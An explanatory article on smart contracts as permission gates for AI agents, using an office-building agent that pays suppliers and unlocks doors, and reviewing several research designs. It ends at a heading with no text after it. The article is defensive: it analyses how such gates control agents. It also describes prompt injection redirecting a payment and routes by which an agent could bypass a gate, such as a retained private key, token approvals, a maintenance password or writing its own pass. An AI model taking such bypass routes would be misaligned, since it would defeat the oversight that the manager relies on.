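# Smart contracts as permission gates for AI agents, and the context they cannot see

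## Smart contracts, AI agents and permission checks

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and none controls alone. Every computer that validates the ledger runs the program with the same inputs and gets the same result. Nick Szabo coined the term and wrote a first introduction to the idea in 1994, according to ethereum.org's *Introduction to smart contracts*. Ethereum, the platform used in most of the work described here, launched in 2015.

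A smart contract can hold money and block its release, so developers have begun to use smart contracts as checks on AI agents. The agent proposes an action, the contract checks it against fixed rules, and the action goes ahead only if it passes. Researchers proposed much the same arrangement in 2019 for smart spaces (rooms and buildings whose networked devices partly run themselves).

Suppose an AI agent runs an office building. It pays the building's suppliers from a blockchain account and controls the doors and heating. One morning it proposes to pay 400 dollars in a stablecoin (a digital token designed to keep the value of one dollar) to a supplier on the manager's approved list. Later that day it proposes to unlock a side door for a courier. The manager wants a smart contract to check both proposals.

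### Transactions and on-chain state

Any change on Ethereum begins with a transaction, which is a signed instruction from an account. Ethereum.org's *Transactions* lists its contents as the sender, the recipient, a signature, an amount of ether (Ethereum's own currency), a counter that numbers the sender's transactions, an optional data field and limits on the fee. The sender broadcasts the transaction, and it waits in a pool until a validator, one of the computers that extend the ledger, includes it in a block. The block later becomes "finalized", after which only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change it. The sender pays for each step of computation, which is measured in units of gas. A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 units, and each rule that a contract checks uses more.

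When the recipient is a contract, the data field contains the instruction. Its first four bytes identify the function to call, and the rest contains the arguments. A stablecoin is a contract, so the 400-dollar payment is a call to the coin's transfer function with two arguments, the supplier's address and the amount. If the coin counts in millionths of a dollar, the amount is 400,000,000. The call has no field for the invoice, the goods or the manager's reason for wanting them.

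A valid transaction changes the on-chain state: the balances of all accounts, together with the code and stored data of all contracts. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of how agents and blockchains interact, write this as a function

δ : S × T → S

where S is the set of possible states and T the set of well-formed transactions. Given a state *s* and a transaction *t*, the function yields the next state δ(*s*, *t*), or nothing at all if *t* is invalid in *s*. A contract that checks a payment is one part of δ, so it can work only with *s*, *t* and a few facts about the current block, such as its timestamp. Every other fact that bears on the payment belongs to the off-chain context.

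### Why a contract cannot look outside

Thousands of computers, called nodes, apply the same transactions and must arrive at the same state. Ethereum.org's *Oracles* illustrates the problem with letting contracts fetch outside data themselves. Suppose a contract requested the current dollar price of ether from a website. The price could change between one node's request and the next, and the website could go offline or be hacked. If one node then computed 3 and another computed 7 from the same transaction, their copies of the ledger would no longer match. A node that joined next year and replayed the history would also need the website to return today's price. Ethereum therefore gives contracts no way to fetch a web page or read a sensor. Outside data can enter only when someone writes it to the blockchain in a transaction, which is what services called oracles do.

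The restriction also applies in the other direction. Fotiou and Polyzos (2019), in *Smart contracts for the Internet of Things*, take a smart building as their use case and point out that a contract cannot operate a device, but it can record an event on the ledger. The device watches for that event and then acts, usually through a trusted gateway computer, because small devices lack the power to follow a blockchain themselves. So when a contract "unlocks" the side door of the office building, it records an event, and a lock controller reads the ledger and releases the lock.

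This isolation is necessary for a contract to always give the same verdict on the same proposal in the same state, which makes contracts attractive as checks. As Fotiou and Polyzos note, not even the contract's owner can interfere with the execution. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes language model outputs as varying from run to run even when the inputs are identical, because the software samples each output from a probability distribution. A contract that checks an agent's proposals therefore applies a fixed rule even though the proposals may vary.

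### What happens when a check fails

Programmers write most Ethereum contracts in the Solidity language, usually writing checks as `require` statements, which contain a condition and an error message in case the condition is false. The developer version of *Introduction to smart contracts* shows a cupcake vending machine with two such conditions on a purchase. The buyer must send at least one ether per cupcake, and the machine must have enough cupcakes in stock.

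If a condition fails, execution stops and the contract reverts. According to Solidity's *Expressions and Control Structures*, a revert undoes every change made in the current call and any calls it triggered, then passes the error to the calling contract. The error normally travels all the way up, so the whole transaction has no effect apart from the fee for the computation already done. A payment therefore cannot be partly completed. If the building's contract deducts 400 dollars from the monthly budget and then finds that the recipient is not on the approved list, the revert restores the 400 dollars to the budget.

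There are exceptions, in which the refused part has no effect but the rest of the transaction proceeds. A calling contract may catch the error and continue. Solidity's low-level call functions also report a failure only by returning "false", which a careless programmer can ignore. A contract that pays a supplier and then records the invoice as settled could, through such a mistake, record a payment that never took place.

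Reverting also undoes only on-chain changes. It cannot relock a door, and Fotiou and Polyzos warn that tying a ledger entry to a physical action, so that both happen or neither does, "is not a trivial task". Reverting also doesn't help once a transaction has passed its checks and become final. Algithami notes that a wrong answer from an ordinary web service, such as a weather feed, does little harm, while a mistaken blockchain transaction can mean a permanent loss. The supplier might agree to send the 400 dollars back, but the manager cannot use the ledger to force a refund, so the contract has to catch any mistake before the transaction becomes final.

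### Accounts with a key and accounts with rules

Ethereum.org's *Ethereum accounts* describes two types of account. Anyone who holds the private key to one type, the externally owned account, controls it. The key is a long secret number used to sign transactions. The network checks only that the signature is valid, that the transaction is next in the account's sequence and that the account can cover the cost. If the building agent held such a key, it could send the entire balance to any address in one transaction, and so could a thief who copied the key.

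A contract account has no private key. Its code controls its funds, and it acts only when a transaction reaches it from outside. A smart account is a contract account used as a wallet, and it can apply rules before moving funds. Contract accounts and externally owned accounts have become less distinct since Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, which lets an externally owned account adopt a contract's code under the EIP-7702 standard.

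The idea of an account with built-in limits is older than the network. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin sketched one a year before launch, and the sketch is still a good way to see what such an account does. Buterin (2014), in *Ethereum and Oracles*, describes a contract with two keys. The second key can withdraw any amount. The first has an allowance that refills at a thousandth of an ether per second, or 86.4 ether a day, up to a ceiling of 10,000. If *b* is the allowance left after the last withdrawal and *n* seconds have gone by since, the first key can withdraw at most

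min(*b* + 0.001*n*, 10,000) ether.

To apply this rule, the contract checks only which key signed, the amount requested, the current block's timestamp, and two numbers in its own storage. Buterin used the example to argue that Ethereum's primary feature is its state, since a limit that runs over days requires a record of what has already been withdrawn. If the building agent holds the first key and the manager holds the second, the same contract controls an AI agent's spending, though nobody had that use in mind in 2014.

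### From a request to a tool call

A language model produces text. Without tools, it suggests a list of steps and the user has to carry them out (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool-using agent writes a structured request that names a piece of software and fills in its inputs, and the program around the model carries out the request.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for this connection. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 so developers would not have to write a new link between every model and every data source. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

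The Model Context Protocol involves the model, a client (the application in which the model runs) and a server (the program that offers the tools). In the sequence given by the specification's page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client first asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The model reads the list alongside the user's request and selects a tool. The client sends the call to the server, which runs it and returns a result. The client then passes the result to the model for the next step.

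In the office building, the manager might type "please settle the cleaning company's invoice for March". Leaving out some bookkeeping fields, the client would then send the server something like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_supplier",
    "arguments": { "supplier": "cleaning-co", "amount_usd": 400 }
  }
}
```

The call omits the word "March" and any reasoning that led the model to this company and this sum. The server then turns the call into a blockchain transaction, replacing the company's name with an address. The contract receives the transaction after both steps, so it lacks the context lost in each. A developer could add a field for the invoice number, but the agent would supply that number, and the contract would have no invoice to check it against.

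MCP has some safeguards of its own. The specification requires servers to validate tool inputs and implement access controls, but it lets developers decide who may do what. It also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call, so agents can run on MCP with nobody watching each call.

### What a permission gate is

A permission gate is a check that must return "allow" before a proposed action can take effect. Xia and colleagues define the blockchain version as a function

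P : A × T × S → {allow, deny}

which takes an agent from the set A, a transaction and a state, and returns one of two answers. A policy contract is a smart contract that computes such a function for an agent. Gates do not have to sit on a blockchain. A bank's server that refuses transfers above a daily limit is one too, and so is a confirmation button in the client. What a contract adds is that whoever operates the agent cannot quietly change the code, and that outsiders can inspect it. The same openness puts the building's list of suppliers and its spending limits on public view.

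Training a model to behave well, by contrast, affects which actions it tends to propose. A well-trained model has a great advantage over a gate because it can take the whole conversation into account, including the word "March". But training only makes good behavior more likely. If a supplier's email contains hidden instructions to pay a different account (an attack known as prompt injection), a model that usually resists such text may occasionally follow it. A gate will still block the payment if the new account is not on the list, regardless of why the agent proposed it.

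Sandboxing confines the agent's software to part of a computer, isolated from other files and networks. This helps if the agent strays from its task. It does little to prevent misuse of the payment and door tools, because the manager connected them on purpose and the agent needs them for its work.

Model Context Protocol recommends that clients log their tool calls for audit, and a blockchain keeps a good record of payments. An auditor can use both to find a mistake and tighten the rules for next time, but the review comes too late to stop the 400 dollar payment. These measures are compatible, and a sensible manager would probably want all of them.

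In the manager's payment case, a policy contract can look up the supplier's address on a stored list, compare 400 dollars with a limit, add up what the agent has spent this month and confirm that the balance is sufficient. The payment can pass all these checks and still be wrong. The cleaners may never have come in March, the manager may already have paid them by bank transfer, or the invoice may be a forgery that the agent accepted as real.

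The contract has less information in the courier case. It could enforce a rule that the agent may unlock the side door only during office hours, because the block's timestamp is enough to apply it. Checking whether anyone is standing outside, whether that person is a courier and whether the building expects a parcel would require a camera, a delivery company's records and somebody's calendar. Two questions remain open: what information the contract would need to decide each case correctly, and how much of it could ever reach the blockchain in a trustworthy form.

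## The smart-space proposal: valid transactions that are wrong in context

Whether the building agent should unlock the side door depends on who is standing outside, but the instruction it sends to the lock is the same whoever is there. *Suspicious Transactions in Smart Spaces* (Samaniego, Espana and Deters, 2019) addresses this problem for connected devices and does not discuss AI agents. It proposes a system that records each instruction on a blockchain and compares it with the current situation before letting the device act.

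### What makes a transaction suspicious

As the smart-space proposal defines them, suspicious transactions "might have a logical structure, but they are not correct" given the present context of the space. That context includes live readings from the surroundings, earlier transactions and the rules in force.

The definition separates two properties that are easy to run together. The nodes of a blockchain can work out whether a transaction *t* is valid in a state *s*. Whether *t* is the right thing to do also depends on the off-chain context, which we can call *c*. A suspicious transaction is then one for which

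valid(*t*, *s*) = true, but correct(*t*, *s*, *c*) = false.

An unlock command with a good signature from an authorized account is valid at any hour. It is correct at eleven in the morning when a courier is at the door, but not at three in the morning when nobody is expected.

Samaniego and colleagues argue that most systems of connected devices are open to attack because they never check *c* before executing an instruction. They cite St. Jude cardiac implants, which hackers could break into. Their list of suspicious transactions is broader than their definition. It includes incorrect firmware sent to devices and unauthorized online payments, but also slow sensor data and failed logins. A system can catch a failed login without knowing anything about the situation in the room. The narrower definition is more useful here because it identifies the errors that remain after every ordinary validity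 check has passed.

### From the ledger to the device

The proposed system has three parts: a private blockchain, a group of programs called iContracts (short for "interactive contracts") and a transaction executor that operates the devices. If the office building used it, an unlock command would go through these steps:

1. The sender submits the command to the blockchain, which is the main entry point. Computers called miners compete to solve a computational puzzle, and the winner adds the command to the ledger. The network is private, but the designers kept this "proof of work" so that outside miners could take part.
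2. An iContracts "factory" assembles the context. It reads the history of transactions from the ledger, and it takes physical data such as the date, temperature and location from sensors.
3. An "evaluator" applies if-else rules to the command and its context. A command that fits only an outdated context, or a completely different one, counts as suspicious and stops there. The evaluator marks any other command as approved.
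4. A "verifier" sends each suspicious command to the user's phone or another trusted device and holds it until the user answers. If the user accepts, the command becomes approved. If the user refuses, the refusal joins the history that the factory will read next time.
5. The executor carries out approved commands on the lock.

Despite their name, iContracts are web services that run on ordinary computers outside the blockchain, not smart contracts. The blockchain's nodes neither execute them nor agree on their verdicts. Samaniego and colleagues chose this arrangement because nobody can edit a deployed smart contract, while conditions in a smart space change quickly. Trusted nodes, and only they, can change an iContract at any time, but each change also needs a two-phase confirmation.

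This gives up much of a contract's value as a check. The blockchain protects the history used in the decision, but whoever controls the trusted nodes controls the rules, and no other computer repeats the evaluation to verify the result.

The factory can read a thermometer, which no smart contract can do. That is a better reason for leaving the blockchain than immutability, because a programmer can make a contract's code immutable and still keep its rules in storage, where an authorized account can edit them.

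The evaluator runs after the ledger has recorded the transaction but before the device acts. This order works well enough for a door, because the ledger entry doesn't move the bolt. If the evaluator stops the command, the door stays shut and the building has a lasting record of the attempt.

The same sequence would be useless for the 400-dollar stablecoin payment, because the supplier would have the money by the time the evaluator marked the transfer as suspicious. The design could block payments only if the ledger recorded a request to pay and a separate system released the money on the executor's instruction. The paper counts unauthorized payments among the transactions to be stopped, but it describes only an executor for devices.

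### One hundred readings and one change

Samaniego and colleagues built a prototype on a private Ethereum network. The network and the iContracts ran on machines with desktop processors and 16 GB of memory. The sensors were programs that imitated thermometers and ran on small Intel Edison boards.

The team first sent 100 transactions that each read the temperature in Celsius. Then, at a random moment, they sent one that changed the configuration so that later readings would be in Fahrenheit. The evaluator found nothing like it in the history, marked it as suspicious and passed it on for the user to decide. They ran the test with gaps of 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds between requests.

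Assembling the context took about 2 seconds, regardless of the gap. The evaluator then needed 0.33 milliseconds on average to read each item of context and less than a second to apply its rules to one, with peaks when the suspicious transaction appeared. A two-second delay wouldn't matter for a thermostat, but people would notice it at a door. This delay is also the figure most likely to grow. The team attributed it to the 100 stored transactions and called for more experiments on whether a longer history would slow the factory down. The history could grow quickly, since a single sensor that reports once a second produces 86,400 readings a day.

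All of these results are about speed. The team did not measure how often the evaluator would miss a wrong transaction or stop a correct one. The test could not have shown this because it included only one kind of ordinary transaction and one exception, so a program that flagged everything except temperature readings would have done just as well.

The team also did not measure the verifiers, because their speed depends on how quickly a user responds. It left out the blockchain and the executor because others had already evaluated such components. The reported times therefore exclude mining and user responses, and no physical device depended on the result. The only physical context in the test was the current date and time, which a smart contract could have taken from the block's timestamp. The prototype thus never used the ability that most distinguishes iContracts from smart contracts, which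 is to use facts about the physical surroundings.

### Why "never seen before" is a weak test

In the experiment, the evaluator approved a transaction if the history contained another of the same kind. If *k*(*t*) is the kind of transaction and *H* the set of kinds already in the history, the rule is

approve *t* if *k*(*t*) ∈ *H*.

The context *c*, on which correctness depends, appears nowhere in this rule except as far as the past happens to resemble the present.

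The change to Fahrenheit may have been correct, if a manager who prefers Fahrenheit ordered it. But if a heating controller elsewhere in the building still expected Celsius, it would treat a comfortable 68 degrees as dangerously hot and shut off the heating. The rule flags the change in both cases, for the same reason. The experiment did not establish which case applied, so even the one transaction that the evaluator caught was only shown to be unusual.

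In the office building, the rule would make the first payment to a newly hired electrician look riskier because it is new, even though it is proper. Paying the cleaning company's March invoice a second time would be improper, but it would look safer because the manager has approved payments of the same amount to that company before.

How well the rule works depends on how finely it sorts transactions into kinds. If "unlock the side door" is a single kind, then approving it once at 11 a.m. sets a precedent for unlocking the door at 3 a.m. If the kind also includes the hour, the day and the courier's name, almost every delivery is new and requires a call to the manager. Finer sorting means fewer wrong approvals but more unnecessary calls, and the experiment doesn't show how fine the sorting should be. The design allows richer if-else rules that use location or temperature, but somebody has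 to know in advance which facts matter and write the rule.

Using the ledger as the history raises another problem, because the blockchain records every transaction before the evaluator sees it, including those the user later refuses. If the rule only looked for a precedent, an attacker's refused first attempt could serve as the precedent for the second. The evaluator would have to distinguish accepted transactions from refused ones, and Samaniego and colleagues do not explain how.

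They called their evaluation preliminary and announced larger experiments, which do not seem to have followed. The lead author's page in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Mayra Samaniego*, last updated in April 2024) lists three later papers, none of them about iContracts. *Access Control Management for Computer-Aided Diagnosis Systems using Blockchain* (Samaniego, Hosseinzadeh Kassani and colleagues, 2020) deals with software that helps clinicians interpret medical images. Samaniego (2022) wrote about data trusts, which let people govern how others use the data from their devices.

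The third paper, *Digital Twins and Blockchain for IoT Management* (Samaniego and Deters, 2023), returns to access control for devices but without the contextual check. In its design, each outside company gets its own "digital twin" of a sensor, a software stand-in that supplies the data so that the company never connects to the sensor itself. Smart contracts store who owns the twin, who may use it, and when the data stream starts and ends. The paper mentions detecting suspicious operations only in a list of earlier uses of blockchains.

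One of their measurements bears on how much history a contract can use. Storing a twin's record in a contract variable used 42,773 units of gas. Writing it to the blockchain's log, a record attached to each transaction, used 29,012, about a third less. But contracts cannot read the log, so even if a building logged the complete history of its doors, a policy contract could not use it.

### Designs that put more of the check on the blockchain

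*Smart Contract-Based Access Control for the Internet of Things* (Zhang, Kasahara and colleagues, 2018), published a year before the iContracts paper, describes a design in which smart contracts make the access decision themselves. Each pair of requester and device has its own access control contract. For each resource and action, such as reading a certain file, the contract stores a permission ("allow" or "deny") and the time of the last request.

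When a request arrives, the contract looks up the permission and checks whether the requester has been asking too often. If the requests are too frequent, it reports this to a judge contract, which records each requester's offences and returns a penalty. A register contract is a directory of all the others.

In the demonstration, two Raspberry Pi computers acted for the requester and the device, while a desktop and a laptop did the mining. Zhang and colleagues set the minimum gap between requests to 100 seconds and the limit to two requests that came too soon. The log shows the contract authorizing one request, then another 32 seconds later. A third, 21 seconds after that, brought a block on further requests. The length of the block in minutes is

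penalty = 2^⌊ℓ/3⌋

where ℓ is the number of offences so far and the brackets mean rounding down. The first offence therefore cost the requester 1 minute, the third 2 minutes and the sixth 4 minutes.

This design largely addresses the worry about immutability. The device's owner can add, change or delete permissions with a transaction, and can replace a whole contract by deploying a new one and changing its address in the register. Every node computes the verdict, so no single operator can alter it. As with iContracts, nothing happens until a miner has included the request in a block, but here the nodes compute the verdict as they process the block, without waiting for a separate service. A gateway computer then passes the result to the device, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the gateway is trustworthy.

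Such a contract can check only who is asking, what they are asking for, how often they ask, and their record of past offences. A burst of requests is a reasonable sign of a malfunction or an attack, but the contract would allow a single unlock command sent at the wrong moment.

Even the timing can be falsified. In the published algorithm, the contract relies on a request time supplied by the requester. A dishonest requester could state a later time, which would make two requests seem far apart or a block on access seem to have expired. Using the timestamp of the blockchain block instead would close this gap.

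Bindra, Eng and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible, Decentralized Access Control for Smart Buildings with Smart Contracts*, approached the problem from the side of the visitor. Their model is the airline boarding pass, which lets a named person through certain gates for a limited time. Someone who hosts a meeting sends a calendar invitation, and software searches a digital model of the building for routes from the entrance to the meeting room. It then shows the host a cost for each route:

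cost = Σ over rooms *r* of [ zone(*r*) + Σ over points *p* in *r* of weight(*p*) × (1 + reach(*p*)) ]

Here zone(*r*) runs from 0 for a public area to 4 for a high-security one. A "point" is a sensor or control that a visitor could read or adjust, weight(*p*) is how sensitive that type of point is, and reach(*p*) is the number of locations it affects. A temperature control with a weight of 0.413 that affects two rooms adds 0.413 × 3, or about 1.24. The researchers chose the weights for the prototype and recommend that a building's managers, owners and occupants set them together.

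After the host picks a route, smart contracts store the visitor's credentials, the start and expiry times, the doors in order and any off-limits equipment. The visitor receives a QR code to scan at each door. An access service reads the stored rule and verifies the time, the permission and whether the visitor has come through the earlier doors. If the contracts don't list the requested item, the service checks the building model to see whether the item belongs to the destination room.

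Reading a contract requires no transaction, so the visitor doesn't wait for a block. In simulations of a building with five conference rooms and up to about 70 participants at a time, a check at a door took 0.26 to 0.37 seconds. Adding an access rule took 13 to 17 seconds on average, but this delay matters little when the host adds the rule the day before.

The three designs can use quite different facts about a proposed action:

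| Design | What produces the verdict | Context it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Samaniego and colleagues | Web services outside the blockchain, with a user deciding suspicious cases | Past transactions and any sensor data connected to the services; only history and the clock in the test |
| Zhang and colleagues | A smart contract that every node runs | Requester, stored permission, stated time of requests, past offences |
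| Bindra and colleagues | An access service that reads smart contracts | Visitor's credentials, time, order of doors, layout and equipment of the building |

Bindra and colleagues also disagree with the premise of the iContracts paper. They considered access control that weighs the risk of each request in its context, but decided against it because buildings "are not that dynamic". They wanted more explicit, less contextual rules. They are probably right about meetings, because the host knows beforehand who is coming and which doors they need. A person can therefore weigh the context once, when the invitation is sent, and the contracts only have to store the result.

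This scheme works less well for a courier. The manager could issue a pass for the side door from two to three o'clock, and the system would correctly refuse it at midnight. But during that hour it would admit anyone with a copy of the code, because the check described in the paper compares the code with the stored rule and does not verify who is holding it. It would also refuse the real courier at ten past three, so somebody would have to notice the delay and issue a new pass. If the manager left that job to the building agent, the agent would be writing the rule that its own request to open the door must satisfy.

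## When an on-chain check controls the action and when it only advises

An on-chain check gives little control over an agent that can grant its own permissions, however strictly the contract enforces them. The check also fails if the agent can bypass it or if the contract's code contains an undiscovered bug. These problems predate blockchains. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the kind of check this would require.

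Anderson called it a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the program's user may do. The design assumes that the attacker may already be a legitimate user who can run any program on the machine. It has three requirements:

- The check must run every time, without exceptions.
- Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
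- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The Honeywell HIS 635, a computer of the time, met none of them. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program called on the operating system for input and output, and the operating system mostly ran with that restriction switched off. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and several test attacks on it had succeeded.

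Anderson argued that any program exempt from the check becomes part of "the security apparatus" and must be just as tamper-proof and verifiable. For the office building, this means listing every program and every key that could pay a supplier or open the side door without the policy contract's approval. The list can be quite short for payments.

### When the contract holds the money

Suppose a smart account holds the building's stablecoins. The coin's contract moves them on the account's instructions, so if a payment breaks the account's rules, no instruction goes out and the money stays where it is. This doesn't depend on anyone choosing to comply. The guarantee covers only this account, though. If the agent also knows the manager's credit card number, the account's rules can't stop it from paying by card.

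Xia and colleagues call ERC-4337 the dominant standard for smart accounts ("ERC" marks Ethereum's standards for contracts and wallets). Creating a simple account of this type takes 381,489 units of gas, about 18 times as much as a plain transfer of ether. As Ethereum's *ERC-4337* describes it, a payment from the account then goes through these steps:

1. The agent's software prepares a request called a UserOperation. It contains the account's address, the call that the account should make, fee limits, a number that prevents reuse and a signature.
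2. The software sends the request to a bundler, a service that collects requests from many accounts. The bundler simulates the validation in step 4 and drops any request that fails.
3. The bundler packs the remaining requests into one ordinary transaction and sends it to a shared contract, the EntryPoint.
4. The EntryPoint asks each account in turn to validate its request. The account verifies the signature, applies any rules that its developer put here, and pays the fee. It can also return a start and end time for the request.
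5. After validating all the requests, the EntryPoint goes through them again and has each account make its call. The 400 dollars move at this point.

The account must accept validation calls only from the EntryPoint, and it should restrict its other functions in the same way. The agent therefore can't skip to step 5. Security then depends heavily on the EntryPoint, which the standard calls a "central trust point". An audit and a formal proof have to establish that the EntryPoint never makes an account's call unless that account's validation has passed. This lets each account's own code stay small, which helps with Anderson's third requirement.

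An agent can still get around a smart account's rules. An externally owned account that has adopted a contract's code under EIP-7702 keeps its original private key, which can sign ordinary transactions that bypass the code, so the agent must not have that key. Stablecoins also have an `approve` function, which authorizes another address to withdraw coins later. Those withdrawals go through the coin's contract, where the smart account's rules don't apply. *Session Policies Overview*, documentation from the smart-account software company Biconomy, gives the example of letting an agent call a trading function, `swap()`, but not `approve()`.

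### How the account checks a session key

The manager can keep the owner's key and give the agent a session key. The agent signs its requests with this key, and the account applies the limits it has stored for the key. Ethereum's *ERC-7780* defines a standard type of add-on module, called a policy, for such limits. Biconomy's contracts check whether the key may call this contract and function, the arguments satisfy the rules, the session is still running and the agent has any uses left. One sample session lasts seven days and allows five trades of 10 dollars. The limits also apply to anyone who steals the key.

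Developers can enforce a limit during validation or during execution. If a request is refused during validation, the bundler drops it and the account pays nothing. Once a request has passed validation, the account pays the fee even if the payment then fails. An agent that kept retrying a payment refused during execution could run up fees, and Biconomy's suggested controls include a cap on gas spending.

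Some limits don't work in validation, however. Bundlers would do a lot of unpaid work if requests passed their simulation and then failed moments later because something had changed. *ERC-7562* (Weiss, Tirosh and colleagues, 2023) therefore bars validation code for requests in the public pool from reading the block's timestamp and most of the data stored in other contracts. Buterin's refilling allowance would break this rule because it depends on the current time. A fixed expiry date is allowed because the account only has to return the date with its validation result. These restrictions don't apply to execution. Bundlers enforce them off the blockchain, and groups of bundlers can agree on looser ones.

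A check can also run in the right place but enforce the wrong limit. Zellic's audit finding *Session key maxAmount parameter is not stateful* describes this flaw in an earlier session-key module for Biconomy's accounts. During validation, the module compared each transfer with the key's maximum amount but kept no running total. The holder of a key with a maximum of 400 dollars could therefore have sent 400 dollars to an authorized recipient repeatedly. Zellic rated the severity critical and the likelihood low.

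The wallet company MetaMask checks its limits during execution. Its *Caveat enforcers* describes small contracts that each implement one restriction on a delegate, which can be an AI agent. MetaMask says that when the delegate acts, the system verifies the signatures, runs a "before" check for each restriction, makes the call and then runs an "after" check for each. An after-check could compare the account's balance with the balance before the call and, if too much has gone, trigger a revert that undoes the payment.

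### The gap between check and act

A contract that confirms a balance and then pays in the same call leaves no time for the balance to change. Nodes process transactions one after another, so no other transaction can slip in between. (The contract could still create a gap itself by calling someone else's code before it pays.)

In ERC-4337, the EntryPoint validates every request in a bundle before it executes any of them, so a permission can change between validation and execution within a single transaction. A reply in *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026), a discussion on a forum for Ethereum developers, describes this problem. Suppose the owner of several buildings stores all the agents' permissions in one registry contract. The manager notices something odd and sends a request to freeze one building agent's permission, and this request lands in the same bundle as a payment by that agent.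 Both requests pass validation. The freeze takes effect first, but the payment still goes through because it was validated before the freeze.

The validation result can't prevent this because it holds only the outcome of the signature check and two timestamps, with no room for a condition such as "only while this permission stands". The fix is to read the permission again when the account makes the call, which MetaMask's before-checks allow.

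The gap between approval and action is larger for doors. A contract might approve the courier's entry at 11:00:00, and the lock might open at 11:00:15. By then the courier may have gone to the front desk, and somebody else may be at the side door. A developer can make the approval expire after a few seconds and work only once, but then the lock controller has to enforce those limits using its own clock and memory.

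### A standard wallet for AI agents

*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) standardizes a smart account for AI agents. The owner registers a policy, and the contract returns a hash, a short string that identifies the policy. To act, the agent signs a statement containing the proposed action and the policy's hash, and calls `executeAction`. The contract must refuse any action that the policy doesn't allow.

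A policy names the agent and the owner, and lists the allowed actions, allowed contracts and blocked contracts. It sets a maximum value per transaction, start and end times, an optional daily limit, and the highest acceptable risk score for the agent. The score comes from a companion standard, ERC-8126, and runs from 0 (least risk) to 100. Although it holds a maximum, the field for this limit is called `minVerificationScore`. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8196*, a developer warned that a programmer who read it as a minimum would disable the check without noticing.

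Cronian and Johnson introduced the standard in March 2026, and it is now Final, which means that its text will not change. In May, Xia and colleagues counted only 2 Final standards among 13 written specifically for AI agents. Final status does not mean that a standard is widely used, and ERC-4337 was already in wide use while still under review at the time of their count.

The developer who raised the naming problem had deployed an implementation on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum. It passed the developer's own 19 tests, but there was no public test suite. Its risk scores came from a stand-in because the developer couldn't find an openly available source of real ones. Cronian replied that real scores were available and that a reference implementation existed and would follow.

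The policy describes allowed actions with words such as "transfer" or "swap", so an agent could sign the word "swap" while the accompanying data called some other function. The developer's contract prevents this mismatch by working out the action from the function identifier in the data.

The standard's fields fit the cleaning company's invoice poorly. They limit value in wei, the smallest unit of ether, but a stablecoin payment sends no ether. It calls the coin's contract, with the amount and recipient among the call's arguments. A policy with only the listed fields could allow transfers of this coin during March, but it couldn't cap the amount or restrict payments to approved suppliers. A wallet developer could add rules that read the arguments, as Biconomy does, but ERC-8196 doesn't require them.

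### When the contract only approves

At the side door, the policy contract can only record a verdict for the lock's controller, or a gateway acting for it, to read. A refusal keeps the door locked only if the controller waits for approval every time and accepts unlock commands no other way. Many controllers also accept commands sent through the manufacturer's app or with a maintenance password, and an agent that obtained the password could open the door without the contract running.

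By Anderson's rule, the controller and the gateway are part of the security apparatus. A lock that verified the blockchain's approvals itself and accepted no other command would come close to what a smart account does for money. Even then, security would depend on the lock's own software refusing unapproved commands, so the contract would only be advising it.

Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system of this kind in *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines*. Its agents used LangChain, a toolkit for AI agents, and the language model GPT-4o mini planned the actions. Before an action went ahead, a "supervisor" agent submitted it to contracts on Hyperledger Fabric, software for private blockchains that admit only known members. The network had three peers, which keep copies of the ledger, and one ordering service, which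 puts transactions in sequence. An execution agent watched for approvals and carried out the approved actions through the Model Context Protocol.

The contract's validation algorithm, slightly condensed, is:

```
input: agent ID, action ID, parameters, hash of the observation

if the agent is not on the list of authorized agents:
    reject
policy = the stored policy for this action ID
if the parameters are outside the policy's safety bounds:
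    announce a safety violation
    reject
save the transaction to the ledger
announce the approval
approve
```

The team tested three tasks: responding to health-monitor alerts, approving restocking orders, and adjusting traffic signals. It also ran a baseline in which the agents called the tools directly. The services behind the tools were simulated.

| | Direct tool calls | With the blockchain check |
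|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions blocked | 0 | 14 |
| Mean time per decision | 1.42 s | 1.82 s |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.38–1.46 s | 1.78–1.86 s |
| Throughput per second | about 55 | about 45 |

The extra 0.4 seconds made decisions 28 percent slower and cut throughput by about 18 percent. The agents' reasoning still took longer than the blockchain, 0.9 to 1.2 seconds compared with 0.35 to 0.45. As the number of parallel agents rose from 5 to 50, response times grew by 11 to 18 percent. Beyond 50, requests began to queue. These delays would be acceptable for ordering stock, and probably for opening a door.

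The safety result shows that checking rules is useful, but it doesn't show what the blockchain contributed. The baseline had no gate, so it could not block anything. The contract blocked 14 actions because they exceeded bounds that somebody had set, and an ordinary program with the same list of agents and the same bounds would have blocked them too. To find out what the blockchain added, the team would have had to compare the contract with the same rules on a single server, preferably with an attacker controlling that server or one of the peers.

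In the baseline, the tools carried out unsafe actions once the agents could call them directly. The contract's protection in the full system therefore depends on the execution agent being the only software that can reach those tools. The team didn't test what would happen if another agent could call them.

The algorithm receives a hash of the observation behind the action, which could later show whether someone had altered the stored observation, but no check uses it. If a faulty sensor reported an empty warehouse, an order for new stock would pass as long as its size was within bounds. As published, the algorithm saves only approved actions to the ledger, so an auditor looking for a pattern of rejected attempts would need another source. Samaniego and colleagues' design, by contrast, recorded every attempt before evaluating it.

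### What a shared ledger adds

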